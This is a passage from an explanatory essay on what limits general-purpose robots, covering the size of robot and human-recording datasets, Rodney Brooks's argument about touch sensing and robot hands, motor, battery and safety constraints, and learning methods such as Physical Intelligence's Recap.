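The gap has barely narrowed if only data from teleoperated robots counts. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces ABC-130K, the largest open set of recordings from teleoperated robots, with 3,553 hours across 195 tasks, or about five months of continuous activity. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds 1,500 hours of household work, partly from robots and partly from handheld grippers.

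Private collections of robot data are not much larger. Physical Intelligence trained its π0 policy on more than 10,000 hours of data, according to *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Xiaomi (2026) collected over 7,200 hours with robots in real homes for its model Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

Most of the growth has come from recording people instead. Generalist AI, a startup that uses wearable devices to record people doing manual work, had over 270,000 hours when it introduced its GEN-0 model, according to *Training power laws translate to robotics*. Five months later, in April 2026, the company reported more than half a million hours in *GEN-1*. Xiaomi used 100,000 hours from hand-held grippers. In November, Nvidia made public 100,000 hours of first-person video with head and hand tracking, a tenth of its internal collection, according to *NVIDIA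 opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026).

The table divides 100,000 years by the size of each collection. The companies report their own totals, and a year here means 8,760 hours.

| Collection | What it records | Hours | Years | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K | Teleoperated robots | 3,553 | 0.4 | About 250,000 times |
| Xiaomi, robot data | Robots in homes | 7,200 | 0.8 | About 120,000 times |
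| Physical Intelligence, π0 | Robots | 10,000 | 1.1 | About 88,000 times |
| Nvidia, open part | People, with head and hand tracking | 100,000 | 11 | About 8,800 times |
| Generalist | People with wearable devices | 500,000 | 57 | About 1,750 times |
| Nvidia, whole collection | People, with head and hand tracking | 1,000,000 | 114 | About 880 times |

The gap is therefore either about as wide as Goldberg found or more than a hundred times narrower, depending on whether recordings of people count as robot data. It also depends on how good the data must be to count. 量子位 reports that the research firm 亿欧智库 estimates the world has about 500,000 hours of high-quality data, which is no more than Generalist alone says it has.

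Forecasts of when the gap will close depend just as much on assumptions. Generalist added at least 230,000 hours in about five months. At that rate, it will take about 1,600 years to reach 100,000 years of data. If its collection instead keeps doubling roughly every six months, the pace those two totals imply, it will take about five years.

Paid collection does not get more efficient with scale. Goldberg complains that eight hours of tedious work yield only eight hours of data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). But 100,000 years of data is 876 million hours, which 438,000 people working full-time could record in a year. At an assumed $10 an hour, their wages would come to about $8.8 billion, less than venture capitalists put into humanoid startups in the first 11 months of 2026. This estimate excludes equipment, labelling and failed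 recordings, but it suggests that the industry could afford a very large volume of human recordings. Those recordings might still not be varied or accurate enough to train a useful robot.

### Robots that gather their own data

Working robots could produce data as a by-product. If 10,000 robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would record 73 million hours a year, or about 8,300 years of data. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 12 years. A fleet ten times the size would need just over a year.

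Ambi's parcel-sorting machines are a real but much smaller example. Goldberg reports that they gathered 22 years of data over four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Seven robots running 20 hours a day would record about as much in that time. He left this data out of his comparison because it concerned general-purpose robots. Sorting machines handle many different packages but do the same job in the same kind of place, and factory robots such as Figure's at BMW do even less varied work.

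Large fleets also need customers, who want robots that already work. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics startup Skild, described this to Understanding AI as a "chicken-and-egg problem". Robots have to do some useful work before they can collect data on the job, and getting them there probably takes a lot of data.

Goldberg proposes getting around the shortage by starting with jobs in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings hardly change, and by combining conventional engineering with learning to make the robots reliable sooner. People handle the remaining failures. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and remote staff help Waymo's driverless taxis in unfamiliar situations. Both companies then used their data to add related skills, such as stacking packages or merging onto a highway. Washing dishes and making beds have much less in common with sorting packages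 than stacking does, so a household robot may need another source of early data.

### Four ways to record real activity

Developers can generate examples in simulation, but simulated contact between hands and objects is often inaccurate. Among the main ways to record real activity, those that capture more detail cost more.

| Method | Main cost | What it captures well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
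| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator for every hour | Movements the robot can actually make | Slow, clumsy handling |
| Wearable devices and hand-held grippers | A person and a cheaper device | Natural speed and fine hand movements | Errors in tracking position |
| First-person video | A person and a camera | A wide range of places and objects | No forces or motor commands, and often rough hand positions |
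| Working robots | A robot reliable enough to employ | Real work and its failures | Narrow range of tasks |

Teleoperation gives the closest match between the recording and the robot that will learn from it, but it is expensive. AgiBot-World, an open set of 3,000 hours, was recorded with a robot that costs $30,000, although Allshire and colleagues chose a cheaper one for ABC-130K. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work hard to demonstrate, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Generalist adds that delays and poor visibility slow operators down, though it trains on data from wearables and so has an interest in how they compare with teleoperation.

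Generalist's own devices are pincers that people wear on their hands, which record small movements and video, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. The company's base model trains on no robot data, and engineers then add about an hour of it for each task. Generalist reports success rates of 99% on several tasks, including folding boxes and packing phones, but these are repeated jobs at fixed stations, not chores in unfamiliar homes.

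Portable devices also produce some unusable recordings. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, used a hand-held gripper that works out its position from camera images, which is difficult in front of a blank wall or other plain surface. At least 98% of the demonstrations were usable when they recorded in a single place, but only 87% to 89% were usable when they recorded across 32 places. Usable data from varied places therefore costs more than the hourly rate for recording suggests.

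First-person video is even easier to collect. In May 2026 a startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free, with cameras under the brims of its cleaners' caps, and planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. Such video can cover many settings. EgoVerse, a collection listed in *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026), contains 1,362 hours from 240 scenes. But software has to estimate the position of each finger from the images, and even an accurate estimate does not show how hard the person squeezed. Hoque and colleagues reduced the tracking error by using an Apple Vision Pro headset, whose calibrated cameras follow every finger joint, but they collected only 829 hours.

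### What happens when researchers vary the data

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of varied training data most directly. They trained robots to pour water into a mug and to place a computer mouse on its pad, using demonstrations from one to 32 environments, each with a different object. They also varied the number of demonstrations in each environment. They tested every policy in eight new environments with new objects.

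Scores rose steadily as the researchers added environments and objects. Extra demonstrations in the same environments stopped helping at about 50 per environment, or about 400 in total with eight environments and about 1,600 with 32. Performance still improved when the researchers spread the same total number of demonstrations over more environments. Four people then spent an afternoon recording two new tasks in 32 environments, and the resulting policies folded towels and unplugged chargers about 90% of the time in new places.

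This does not necessarily contradict the idea of a 100,000-year shortage, because each policy did only one short task, and high reliability needs far more variety. The policy for the mouse scored about 0.93 out of 1 after training in 32 environments. Lin and colleagues' fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 environments, 37 times as many, though they did not test this. The experiment also relied on internet data. The water-pouring policy scored 0.90 when its vision network had already been trained on a large collection of images, but only 0.03 when the same network started without that earlier training.

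In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with longer household chores. They trained versions of the policy on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, giving each version the same number of distinct training samples. The robots then put dishes in a sink, packed items into a drawer, put away laundry and made a bed in mock homes they had not seen. Performance generally improved with more locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on the test homes themselves, so its remaining failures probably had little to do with the unfamiliar rooms.

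The policy had only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of its examples came from other sources, such as fixed robot arms, laboratory tasks and captioned images. Removing the data from other robots made the results significantly worse. Training directly on data from the test homes did not make up for leaving out the other sources. Removing the web data had no significant effect on the chores but made the robot worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object. Black and colleagues think nobody can cover every plausible kitchen by collecting robot data alone. Their results suggest that combining different kinds of data can partly make up for a shortage of one kind.

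Combining datasets gives researchers more data, but the data may be inconsistent. Open X-Embodiment contains more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot, contributed by over 20 institutions. Allshire and colleagues find it hard to use because the quality varies widely and the descriptions of tasks and movements are unreliable.

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of data volume on a larger scale. They trained policies at Nvidia on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person human video, then trained each one further on a small number of robot demonstrations. The robot had two hands with 22 movable joints each, and its five tasks included sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe. Its average task-completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

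Zheng and colleagues see no sign of diminishing returns, which is true per doubling of the amount of video but not per hour. Twenty times as much video is a little over four doublings, and each doubling added about 0.09 to the score on average. If that rate held throughout, going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours would have raised the score no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000, while requiring ten times as much additional video.

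They also fitted a formula to the policy's error in predicting human hand movements:

error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but the predicted error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squared errors. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the tested range. Even so, the line reaches zero at roughly 3 million hours, so the trend must flatten long before Tan's 1 billion.

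EgoScale also helps to separate the effect of data from that of training compute, which Figure's test on household chores did not do. Policies trained on 1,000 or 2,000 hours of recordings improved at first, but with further training their predictions stopped improving or got worse. Those trained on 10,000 hours or more kept improving. The policies trained on the smaller sets were therefore limited by a shortage of data rather than computation.

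The experiment cannot show whether the amount or the variety of video made the difference, because adding hours also added places, tasks and objects. It also did not test the robot in unfamiliar homes. The researchers had demonstrated the same tasks on the robot beforehand and arranged the objects in matching positions for each trial.

A small amount of carefully matched data was especially useful. Zheng and colleagues used the same camera arrangement to record about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks. After training on these recordings and the large video collection, the policy learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 matched human ones, and succeeded 88% of the time. Versions trained without the large collection or without the matched recordings failed.

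Generalist and Xiaomi report that their models also improve with more data. But Generalist's newer model had more computing power and better algorithms as well, and Xiaomi's results combine larger datasets with larger networks. The evidence for variety is stronger, because Lin and colleagues and Black and colleagues changed the number of places while limiting or fixing the amount of data. Total hours are therefore a poor measure of the shortage, since a thousand hours in one kitchen may teach a household robot less than ten hours in each of a hundred kitchens.

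Some companies value repetition more. Andrei Danescu, whose company Dexory sells warehouse-scanning robots and the data they collect, told Fortune that useful data is repetitive and boring because a system has to observe the same operation every day to learn how it changes. His robots continually track stock in the same buildings, whereas a home robot has to work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

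## The case for the body: touch, hands and actuators

Video of people working with their hands doesn't record how hard their fingers press. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks argues that this omission will prevent today's humanoids from becoming dexterous, or skilled with their hands. Brooks, who answered Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* in 2019, has built humanoids since 1992, and one of his companies sold thousands of them to factories. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors, so he has a financial interest in the question.

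### Signals people already knew how to record

Learning from large datasets has succeeded at turning speech into text, labelling images and producing language. Brooks argues that in each case, engineers gave the learning program a signal that people had already refined for human use. A speech program might measure sound 16,000 times a second, cut the measurements into pieces 25 milliseconds long and split each piece into high and low frequencies. Much of this processing comes from telephone engineers, who wanted to fit more calls onto a wire and had to find out which parts of the sound listeners didn't need. Cameras let people understand scenes they aren't there to see, and writing lets them understand messages they aren't there to hear.

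The essay's most useful idea is that if a listener can understand a compressed phone call, the compressed signal must still contain what is needed to understand speech, so a program has a chance of learning from it. Nobody can yet make the same check for touch, because there is no established way to record what a fingertip feels and replay it on someone else's finger. As a result, nobody knows which parts of the sensation a recording has to keep.

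Brooks therefore thinks that companies training robots on video of human hands are collecting the wrong data. He singles out Figure and Tesla. Figure had just announced that it would teach its robots from first-person video, and Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while doing chores such as folding T-shirts. Figure has since put touch sensors in its robots' fingertips, but its Index collection still consists of video.

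Three examples are a small sample, and one was already partly out of date, since newer image networks work with much less of the built-in structure that Brooks treats as essential. His point about recording still holds, because even those networks need photographs.

One of Brooks's readers raised a harder objection, based on language models. These became fluent from text alone, although sceptics had said that no program could, because words refer to things it never sees or feels. A program with enough video might similarly learn to infer forces that nobody measured. Images contain some clues to force, such as the dent a finger makes in a cushion, and Physical Intelligence's robots inserted keys using only cameras. Brooks told another reader that he objects to relying on ordinary cameras alone, not to replacing touch with other kinds of sensor.

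Brooks's argument is as much about data as about the body. A robot hand with perfect artificial skin would have few touch recordings to learn from, and a robot without skin could make little use of even a vast store of them. Improving only one might achieve very little, as in the example where the smallest input decides the result. An engineer who agrees with him would have to build the sensors and collect the data together.

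### What a hand can feel

Brooks reports that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Corniani and Saal (2020), in *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body*, also use the 17,000 figure, from a 1979 study by Roland Johansson and Åke Vallbo, but make clear that it counts nerve fibres, not receptors. A fibre often branches to many receptors, and one hand has more than 155,000 receptors of a single type, the Meissner corpuscle.

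The fibres fall into four types. Fast-adapting fibres send signals only when the skin is moving or vibrating, while slowly adapting ones also respond to steady pressure or stretch.

| Fibre type and its receptor | Fibres in one hand | Fibres per cm² at the fingertip | Skin area each fibre covers | Main information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-adapting I (Meissner) | 7,310 | 141 | 13 mm² | Movement across the skin, including slight slips |
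| Slowly adapting I (Merkel) | 4,250 | 70 | 11 mm² | Pressure, shape and texture |
| Slowly adapting II (Ruffini) | 3,230 | About 12 | 59 mm² | Stretching of the skin |
| Fast-adapting II (Pacinian) | 2,200 | About 25 | 101 mm² | Vibration |

The densities add up to about 250 fibres per square centimetre, so a fingertip with four square centimetres of sensitive skin would have the 1,000 that Brooks mentions. The muscles and tendons that move the hand also contain sensors. Muscle spindles detect a muscle's length and how far it stretches, and Golgi tendon organs detect how hard it is pulling. Other nerve endings respond to heat, cold and pain.

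More computing power would not make up for missing touch sensors, because touch produces much less data than sight. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres to the brain, roughly 60 times as many as serve the skin of one palm and its fingers. Moravec allowed 100 computer instructions for each signal from the retina. At that rate, a computer that read 17,000 touch signals a thousand times a second would need 1,700 MIPS, well below the 10,000 MIPS of a home computer in 2008. This crude estimate suggests that the difficulty lies in building the sensors and learning what their signals mean.

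### Experiments with numb fingers

In a film from Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In a second film, she tries again after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, cannot lift one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles with the next while trying to turn it. She eventually lights it, but takes about four times as long. Brooks takes this as a sign that humanoids will need better touch sensing than anyone has yet built, even in a laboratory.

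Films of one person can show that losing touch can have a large effect, but not how large the effect usually is. She had also just lost a sense she had relied on all her life, while a robot that never had touch would learn other ways to do the job from the start. She kept the force sensing in her muscles and the feeling in the rest of her hand, so the films don't show what happens without any touch.

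In *Roles of glabrous skin receptors and sensorimotor memory in automatic control* (1984), Johansson and Westling asked nine people to pinch a small object between thumb and index finger, lift it about two centimetres and hold it for ten seconds. The researchers changed the surface between sandpaper, suede and silk, and kept the light too dim for anyone to see which was which. Sensors in the object recorded how hard each person squeezed and lifted.

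The task has a simple physical limit. Friction at the two fingertips has to support the object's weight, so the smallest grip that prevents a slip is

grip force = weight ÷ (2 × coefficient of friction)

The coefficient of friction measures how well the skin grips the surface. The usual object weighed 400 grams, so it pulled down with a force of about 3.9 newtons. Each finger has to press with about 2 newtons if the coefficient is 1.0, and with 4.9 newtons if the surface is more slippery and the coefficient is 0.4.

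People stayed slightly above this limit on every surface, without being told to pay attention to their grip. They began adjusting to the surface about 0.1 seconds after first touching it. If the object slipped slightly, they tightened their grip within 0.06 to 0.08 seconds and kept the tighter grip afterwards. Johansson and Westling repeated the tests on three people with numbed fingers and concluded that matching grip to friction depends on signals from the skin.

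Video leaves out some of what touch detects. A camera that takes 30 images a second records about two images between a slip and the correction. It cannot directly capture vibrations faster than 15 cycles a second, whereas the Pacinian fibres respond to vibrations of about 40 to 400 cycles a second. A controller like Helix's is fast enough to react, but it needs a sensor that detects the slip. Without one, a robot can squeeze harder than necessary, which works for towels and boxes but not for a bag of crisps.

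Touch mattered less in a more recent experiment. In *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people to move small metal pegs between a tray and a row of holes only half a millimetre wider than the pegs. They then numbed the thumb, index finger and middle finger of one hand by injection. Beforehand, people could distinguish two points on a fingertip that were three to four millimetres apart. Afterwards, they could not distinguish points even 15 millimetres apart.

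With numb fingers, everyone still completed the task, but they took longer, pressed harder and watched their hands more closely. In one of the two groups, people placing pegs normally looked ahead of their hand by about 0.16 seconds, but by only 0.07 seconds when their fingers were numb. Six of them had first received a harmless salt-water injection, which did not slow them in the same way. Ung and colleagues conclude that sight made up for part of the lost touch. Cameras in a robot's palms could plausibly do something similar.

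Experiments that numb the hand may also overstate how much touch matters to a robot, because the anaesthetic weakens the hand. In *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits*, people gripped less hard after an injection numbed some of their fingers, and even the fingers that still had feeling lost strength. Some of the clumsiness in such experiments may therefore come from weak muscles, whereas a robot's motors don't lose strength when a touch sensor is missing.

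However, people can learn to do only so much without touch. *How predictive is grip force control*, a study of people with no bodily sensation, concludes that people need at least occasional feedback on whether earlier attempts worked in order to set their grip in advance. A reader reminded Brooks of a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what a factory or nursing job demands. He gave the example of reaching into a bag's inner pocket and picking out the right object by feel, which a person could not do just by watching their hand.

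Sight may be able to replace touch, but only at a slower speed. Robots are slower than people at inserting keys by about as much as numbness slowed the woman with the match. But the best robots are just as slow at folding towels, which requires little touch, so a lack of touch sensors can't be the only reason robots are slow.

### Gears, friction and heat

A finger has to push hard and move quickly, and its motor has to fit in a small space. Electric motors spin fast but produce little turning force, or torque, so engineers add gears. A gear ratio of 100 to 1 makes the joint turn a hundred times more slowly than the motor, with up to a hundred times the torque.

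Suppose a fingertip 8 centimetres from the knuckle has to push with 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two litres of water. The knuckle needs a torque of 1.6 newton-metres. If the motor can produce 0.01 newton-metres, it needs a gear ratio of at least 160 to 1. At a motor speed of 6,000 turns a minute, the knuckle would take 0.4 seconds to bend through a right angle. Halving the gear ratio would halve that time, but the finger would push half as hard.

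Gears also make light contact hard to detect from the motor. A controller can estimate the force on a finger from the current its motor draws, but friction in the motor and gears distorts the estimate. In the example, friction of only 0.001 newton-metres at the motor becomes 0.16 at the knuckle, equivalent to 2 newtons at the fingertip. This could mask any lighter touch, including the weight of a 200-gram object resting on the finger. The gears also multiply the motor's resistance to sudden changes of speed by the square of the gear ratio, here 25,600, so a finger that hits something unexpectedly behaves as if it were much heavier. Brooks told a reader that some of the sensing must be in the skin that touches the object, because motors elsewhere in the hand can't do it all.

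A larger motor would need less gearing and could sense contact better, but a hand has no room for 20 large motors. Small motors also produce less torque for their weight. With the same materials and maximum safe temperature, a motor half as long, wide and deep weighs an eighth as much but produces only about an eleventh of the torque. The designer has to make up the difference with more gearing, which makes the finger slower and less sensitive.

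Heat limits how long a robot hand can grip. A motor holding a heavy pan in place does no mechanical work, but the current flowing through its wires still warms them. This heating rises with the square of the torque, so gripping twice as hard produces four times as much heat. Motors packed close together also warm each other.

Designers can move the motors to the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, much as the human body does with muscles and tendons. This leaves more room in the fingers and keeps the motors' heat away from them. But the cables stretch, rub against their guides and wear out, and the friction makes light contact harder to detect.

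Brooks doesn't expect these machines to improve the way computers did. Chips got cheaper largely because engineers kept making their parts smaller, but a robot that lifts a box still has to be strong enough to lift it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his estimate that robots may be about four times as large as they need to be for the loads people handle, so their price might eventually fall by a factor of four.

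Prices have fallen further than that in the past. The roboticist Ludovic Righetti told Hindustan Times that one of his first humanoids cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s, and that an equivalent Chinese machine now costs about $50,000. The drone industry created a market for small, strong motors, and demand for electric cars funded better batteries. Mass production can thus reduce prices much faster than machines shrink. But Brooks objects to humanoids mainly because of their hands, which don't necessarily improve as robots get cheaper.

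### Two fingers or five

The most common robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, which has two flat fingers that move together and apart. Engineers developed it in the mid-1960s. Brooks used such grippers at Stanford in the 1970s, and the one his company sold in the 2010s differed only in having a camera inside. The German manufacturer Schunk sells more than 1,000 kinds of parallel-jaw gripper. According to Brooks, no one has yet made jointed fingers tough, strong and durable enough for industrial work.

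A gripper avoids most of the mechanical problems of a jointed hand. A single motor can drive both fingers from the base, where there is more room for it, and few wires or gears have to pass through a moving joint. A gripper is also less likely to break. If each powered joint had a 1% chance of failing in a given month, a hand with 20 of them would have an 18% chance of at least one failure, compared with 1% for a gripper with one.

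Suction cups, the other common type of robot hand, are even simpler. They need a surface to stick to, and shipping companies have increasingly adopted soft packaging that suits them, which was easier than building a better hand. But homes are full of objects that nobody designed for robots. Brooks points to chores that his colleague Holson devised. In one, a robot has to hang up a man's shirt that has a sleeve inside out and at least one button fastened. In another, it has to clean peanut butter off its own hand.

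Wear also affects less visible parts, such as wires. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires inside its machines to survive at least 20 million bends, Hindustan Times reports. If a finger bent once every two seconds for 20 hours a day, a wire built to that standard would last about a year and a half. That may be enough for a warehouse with a maintenance team, but a household would have to pay for a technician or a replacement hand.

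| Measure | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Joints | A little over 20 independent movements | 22 movable joints in the hands used for EgoScale; one movement in a parallel-jaw gripper |
| Force | Several hundred newtons in a full squeeze | Jointed fingers too weak for industrial use, according to Brooks |
| Speed of correction | 0.06–0.08 seconds after a slip | A new command every 0.005 seconds in Helix, if a sensor detects the slip |
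| Touch | About 17,000 nerve fibres | Often none in grippers; fingertip sensors in some newer hands |
| Lifetime | Decades, with self-repair | At least 20 million bends is Reflex's target for its wires |

Robots are thus closest to people in the number of joints and the speed of their controllers, and furthest behind in touch and durability. Researchers have long worked on better touch sensors, and Johansson helped to design one that imitated the mechanics of a fingertip. *Biomimetic Tactile Sensor Array* (Wettels, Santos and colleagues, 2008), which describes that sensor, attributed robot hands' poor performance in unpredictable places to a lack of touch. A fingertip sensor has to detect tiny forces in the part of the hand that takes the most knocks and rubbing, which helps to explain why progress has been slow.

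Hindustan Times gives a very different assessment, saying in 2026 that the best robot hands "match, or surpass" the dexterity of a human hand, but it doesn't name the hands or give a measurement. In the same article, Righetti says that robot hands can be extremely dexterous but can't match human sensitivity, since people can easily find a grain of sand by touch or notice small differences in temperature. The article therefore seems to use "dexterity" to mean how well a hand can move.

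Brooks uses "dexterity" to mean the ability to do a wide range of manual jobs, which includes feeling the object and knowing what to do next. He writes that humanlike robot hands sometimes perform one task well on video but do not generalise far beyond it. A hand that bends its fingers as freely as a person's may still be unable to button a shirt.

Neither source offers a way to tell whether a failure comes from the hand or the policy. A hand that moves well but fails in a kitchen may lack touch, training or both. Brooks's evidence from past failures doesn't settle this either, because most of the jointed hands he describes ran on older control methods that relied on geometry. His observation about durability is stronger, because a finger that wears out in a few months is a problem with the body even if the policy improves.

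Reflex's design fits this reading. Its two-metre-tall robot has many-jointed arms, but it has pincers for hands and a wheeled base. Hindustan Times notes that a more dexterous hand costs more and may be unnecessary if pincers can do the job.

### Batteries and falls

A humanoid has to carry its energy supply, and a bigger battery makes it heavier. Suppose a robot weighs 55 kilograms without its battery and uses 8 watts per kilogram of total weight, while the battery stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram.

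| Battery weight | Total weight | Power used | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 60 kg | 480 watts | 2.1 hours |
| 10 kg | 65 kg | 520 watts | 3.8 hours |
| 20 kg | 75 kg | 600 watts | 6.7 hours |
| 220 kg | 275 kg | 2,200 watts | 20 hours |

Quadrupling the battery from 5 to 20 kilograms roughly triples the running time. A 20-hour working day on one charge would require a battery four times as heavy as the rest of the robot, so the robot would have to recharge or change batteries several times a day. This raises the cost of each working hour and matters most in factories, since a household robot can recharge between chores. Battery life has little to do with why a robot has trouble handling a shirt.

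Humanoids use extra energy because of the way they walk. People store energy in their tendons, especially the Achilles tendon, and reuse it on the next step. Some simple mechanical walkers can go down a gentle slope without a motor. Brooks explains that current humanoids instead have stiff bodies and use powerful motors to correct their balance. If such a robot falls, its legs may still be moving fast and can seriously injure someone nearby. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size robot when it walks.

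Small humanoids are much safer, but Brooks warns that their safety doesn't carry over to larger ones. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and he estimates that its motors must supply eight times as much energy. It also falls from twice the height, so it hits the ground with about 16 times the energy.

Brooks accepts that Agility Robotics' Digit stores some energy as it walks, but he was close to one when it fell a few years ago and has not gone near a walking one since. Robots can work behind barriers, as Figure's did at BMW, but a robot that helps an elderly person out of bed has to touch them. Balance and safety are therefore physical limits on using robots for home care, even if their hands are good enough.

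Wheels remove much of this problem, though not on stairs. Brooks expects that within 15 years companies will use the word "humanoid" for machines with wheels, one to three arms, and often grippers or suction cups. He also predicted in 2025 that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called this "a few-years-away problem" six months earlier. Brooks's forecast covers only robots that can use their hands, so a wheeled machine with pincers could earn money well before then without proving him wrong.

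## The case for learning methods: how much robots learn from what they have

A fourth view is that robots make poor use of the computing power, recordings and hands they already have. People become skilled with their hands from much less experience than companies have now recorded, so robots may mainly lack a good way to learn.

Sutton, whose *The Bitter Lesson* credited progress in AI to general methods and cheap computing, has made a similar argument. In August 2026 he said that AI's next leap will come from agents that keep learning from the world they operate in, rather than from more human-made data, according to eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast*. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, says robots are held back because they can't carry skills over from one task to another or manage the most delicate parts of a movement, according to CzechCrunch's *Vědci opustili skvělé kariéry a plní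 si miliardový sen*. Wang sells robot bodies, so he has a commercial interest in attributing the problem mostly to software.

### Counting the hours

Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 105,000 hours by age 18 (16 × 365 × 18 = 105,120). In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported that the company had collected 270,000 hours of data and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, Generalist collects as many hours every ten or eleven weeks as a person is awake in their first 18 years. Dyna Robotics (2026) has since announced a model trained on over 1 million hours of first-person video, which the company equates to 170 years of waking life.

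| Experience | Hours | Compared with a person aged 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Person aged 8 | 46,720 at most | 0.4 times |
| Person aged 18 | 105,120 | 1 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 2.6 times |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 | 4.8 times |
| Dyna Robotics, August 2026 | 1,000,000 | 9.5 times |

Generalist and Dyna Robotics both use recordings of people rather than robots. ABC-130K comes from robots, but it amounts to only about seven months of a person's waking life. Robots therefore have more experience than a person only if recordings of people count as robot experience.

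If they do count, the comparison is in some ways too favorable to robots. Brooks notes that any eight-year-old can do the chores Holson devised, and an eight-year-old has been awake for fewer than 47,000 hours. Children also spend many of those hours listening, watching or sitting still, while the recordings mostly show people using their hands.

The gap is more striking for a single new skill. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence needed 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. A child who can already get dressed would probably need only a few tries.

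Generalist's results show performance still improving as its dataset grew, so data may well be the binding constraint. The results don't support the company's 2025 announcement that robotics was "no longer limited by data".

### Is a human hour worth more?

The count of waking hours leaves out the head start that evolution gave people. Brooks describes how, before birth, bursts of activity among neighbouring cells in the retina guide nerve fibres to matching places in the brain, so the image is already in order when a baby first opens its eyes.

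But the human genome is too small to pass on anything like a library of recordings. It has about 3 billion letters from an alphabet of four, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. Generalist has processed dozens of petabytes, more than ten million times as much. People must therefore inherit mostly a body, some basic wiring and a way of learning. This head start partly supports the case for learning methods, although evolution took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to find a good one.

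Evolution also can't have prepared anyone for zips or jar lids. Robots have a head start of their own, because developers often begin with networks already trained on images and text from the internet. Lin and colleagues' water-pouring policy barely worked without that earlier training.

Touch is a more serious problem for the comparison, because a child feels forces that video doesn't record. If a task depends on those forces and the images don't reveal them, a better learning method can't help.

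Children also choose what to try. A child who drops a cup sees what her grip did and can change it. A policy that learns from recordings is trained on someone else's choices, mostly good ones, and gets little information about its own mistakes. A child therefore learns more from an hour of experience than a robot does from an hour of recordings, but engineers can reduce this difference by letting the robot practise.

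The hours may differ in quality too. Generalist trained models on eight datasets gathered in different ways, some from set tasks and others from people doing anything they liked. It concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume. However, the models' errors in predicting hand movements differed by less than 5% between the best and worst datasets, and Generalist did not list the datasets' sizes, so the results are weak evidence of how quality compares with volume. The recordings are clearly more varied than a child's experience, because they come from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, while a child learns to handle objects in a few rooms.

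### Learning from the robot's own attempts

When a policy trained to copy demonstrations makes small errors, the robot ends up in situations the demonstrator never encountered, where it makes larger errors. The policy also can't be expected to do better than the person it copies. Physical Intelligence says it is relatively easy to get such a policy to succeed some of the time but hard to make it reliable. Training the policy to copy its own past attempts wouldn't help, since it would learn to repeat its mistakes.

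*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes Recap, a reinforcement learning method from Physical Intelligence that starts from a policy already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot attempts a task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over by remote control to correct a mistake.

A second network, the value function, learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain before the robot finishes. Each step costs one point, and a failed attempt incurs a large penalty. The training program then scores each movement by its advantage:

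advantage = points over the next few steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps, so the value is −100. If it predicts 80 more ten steps later, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, which means the robot is ten steps ahead of the original prediction. If it instead predicts 95 more, perhaps because a sleeve slipped, the advantage is −5.

The program labels each movement "positive" or "negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, and trains the policy on all of them. Corrections by people always get the positive label. When the robot goes back to work, engineers give the policy the positive label as an input, so it produces the kind of movement that had that label in training. Failed attempts remain useful because the policy learns to tell them apart from good ones.

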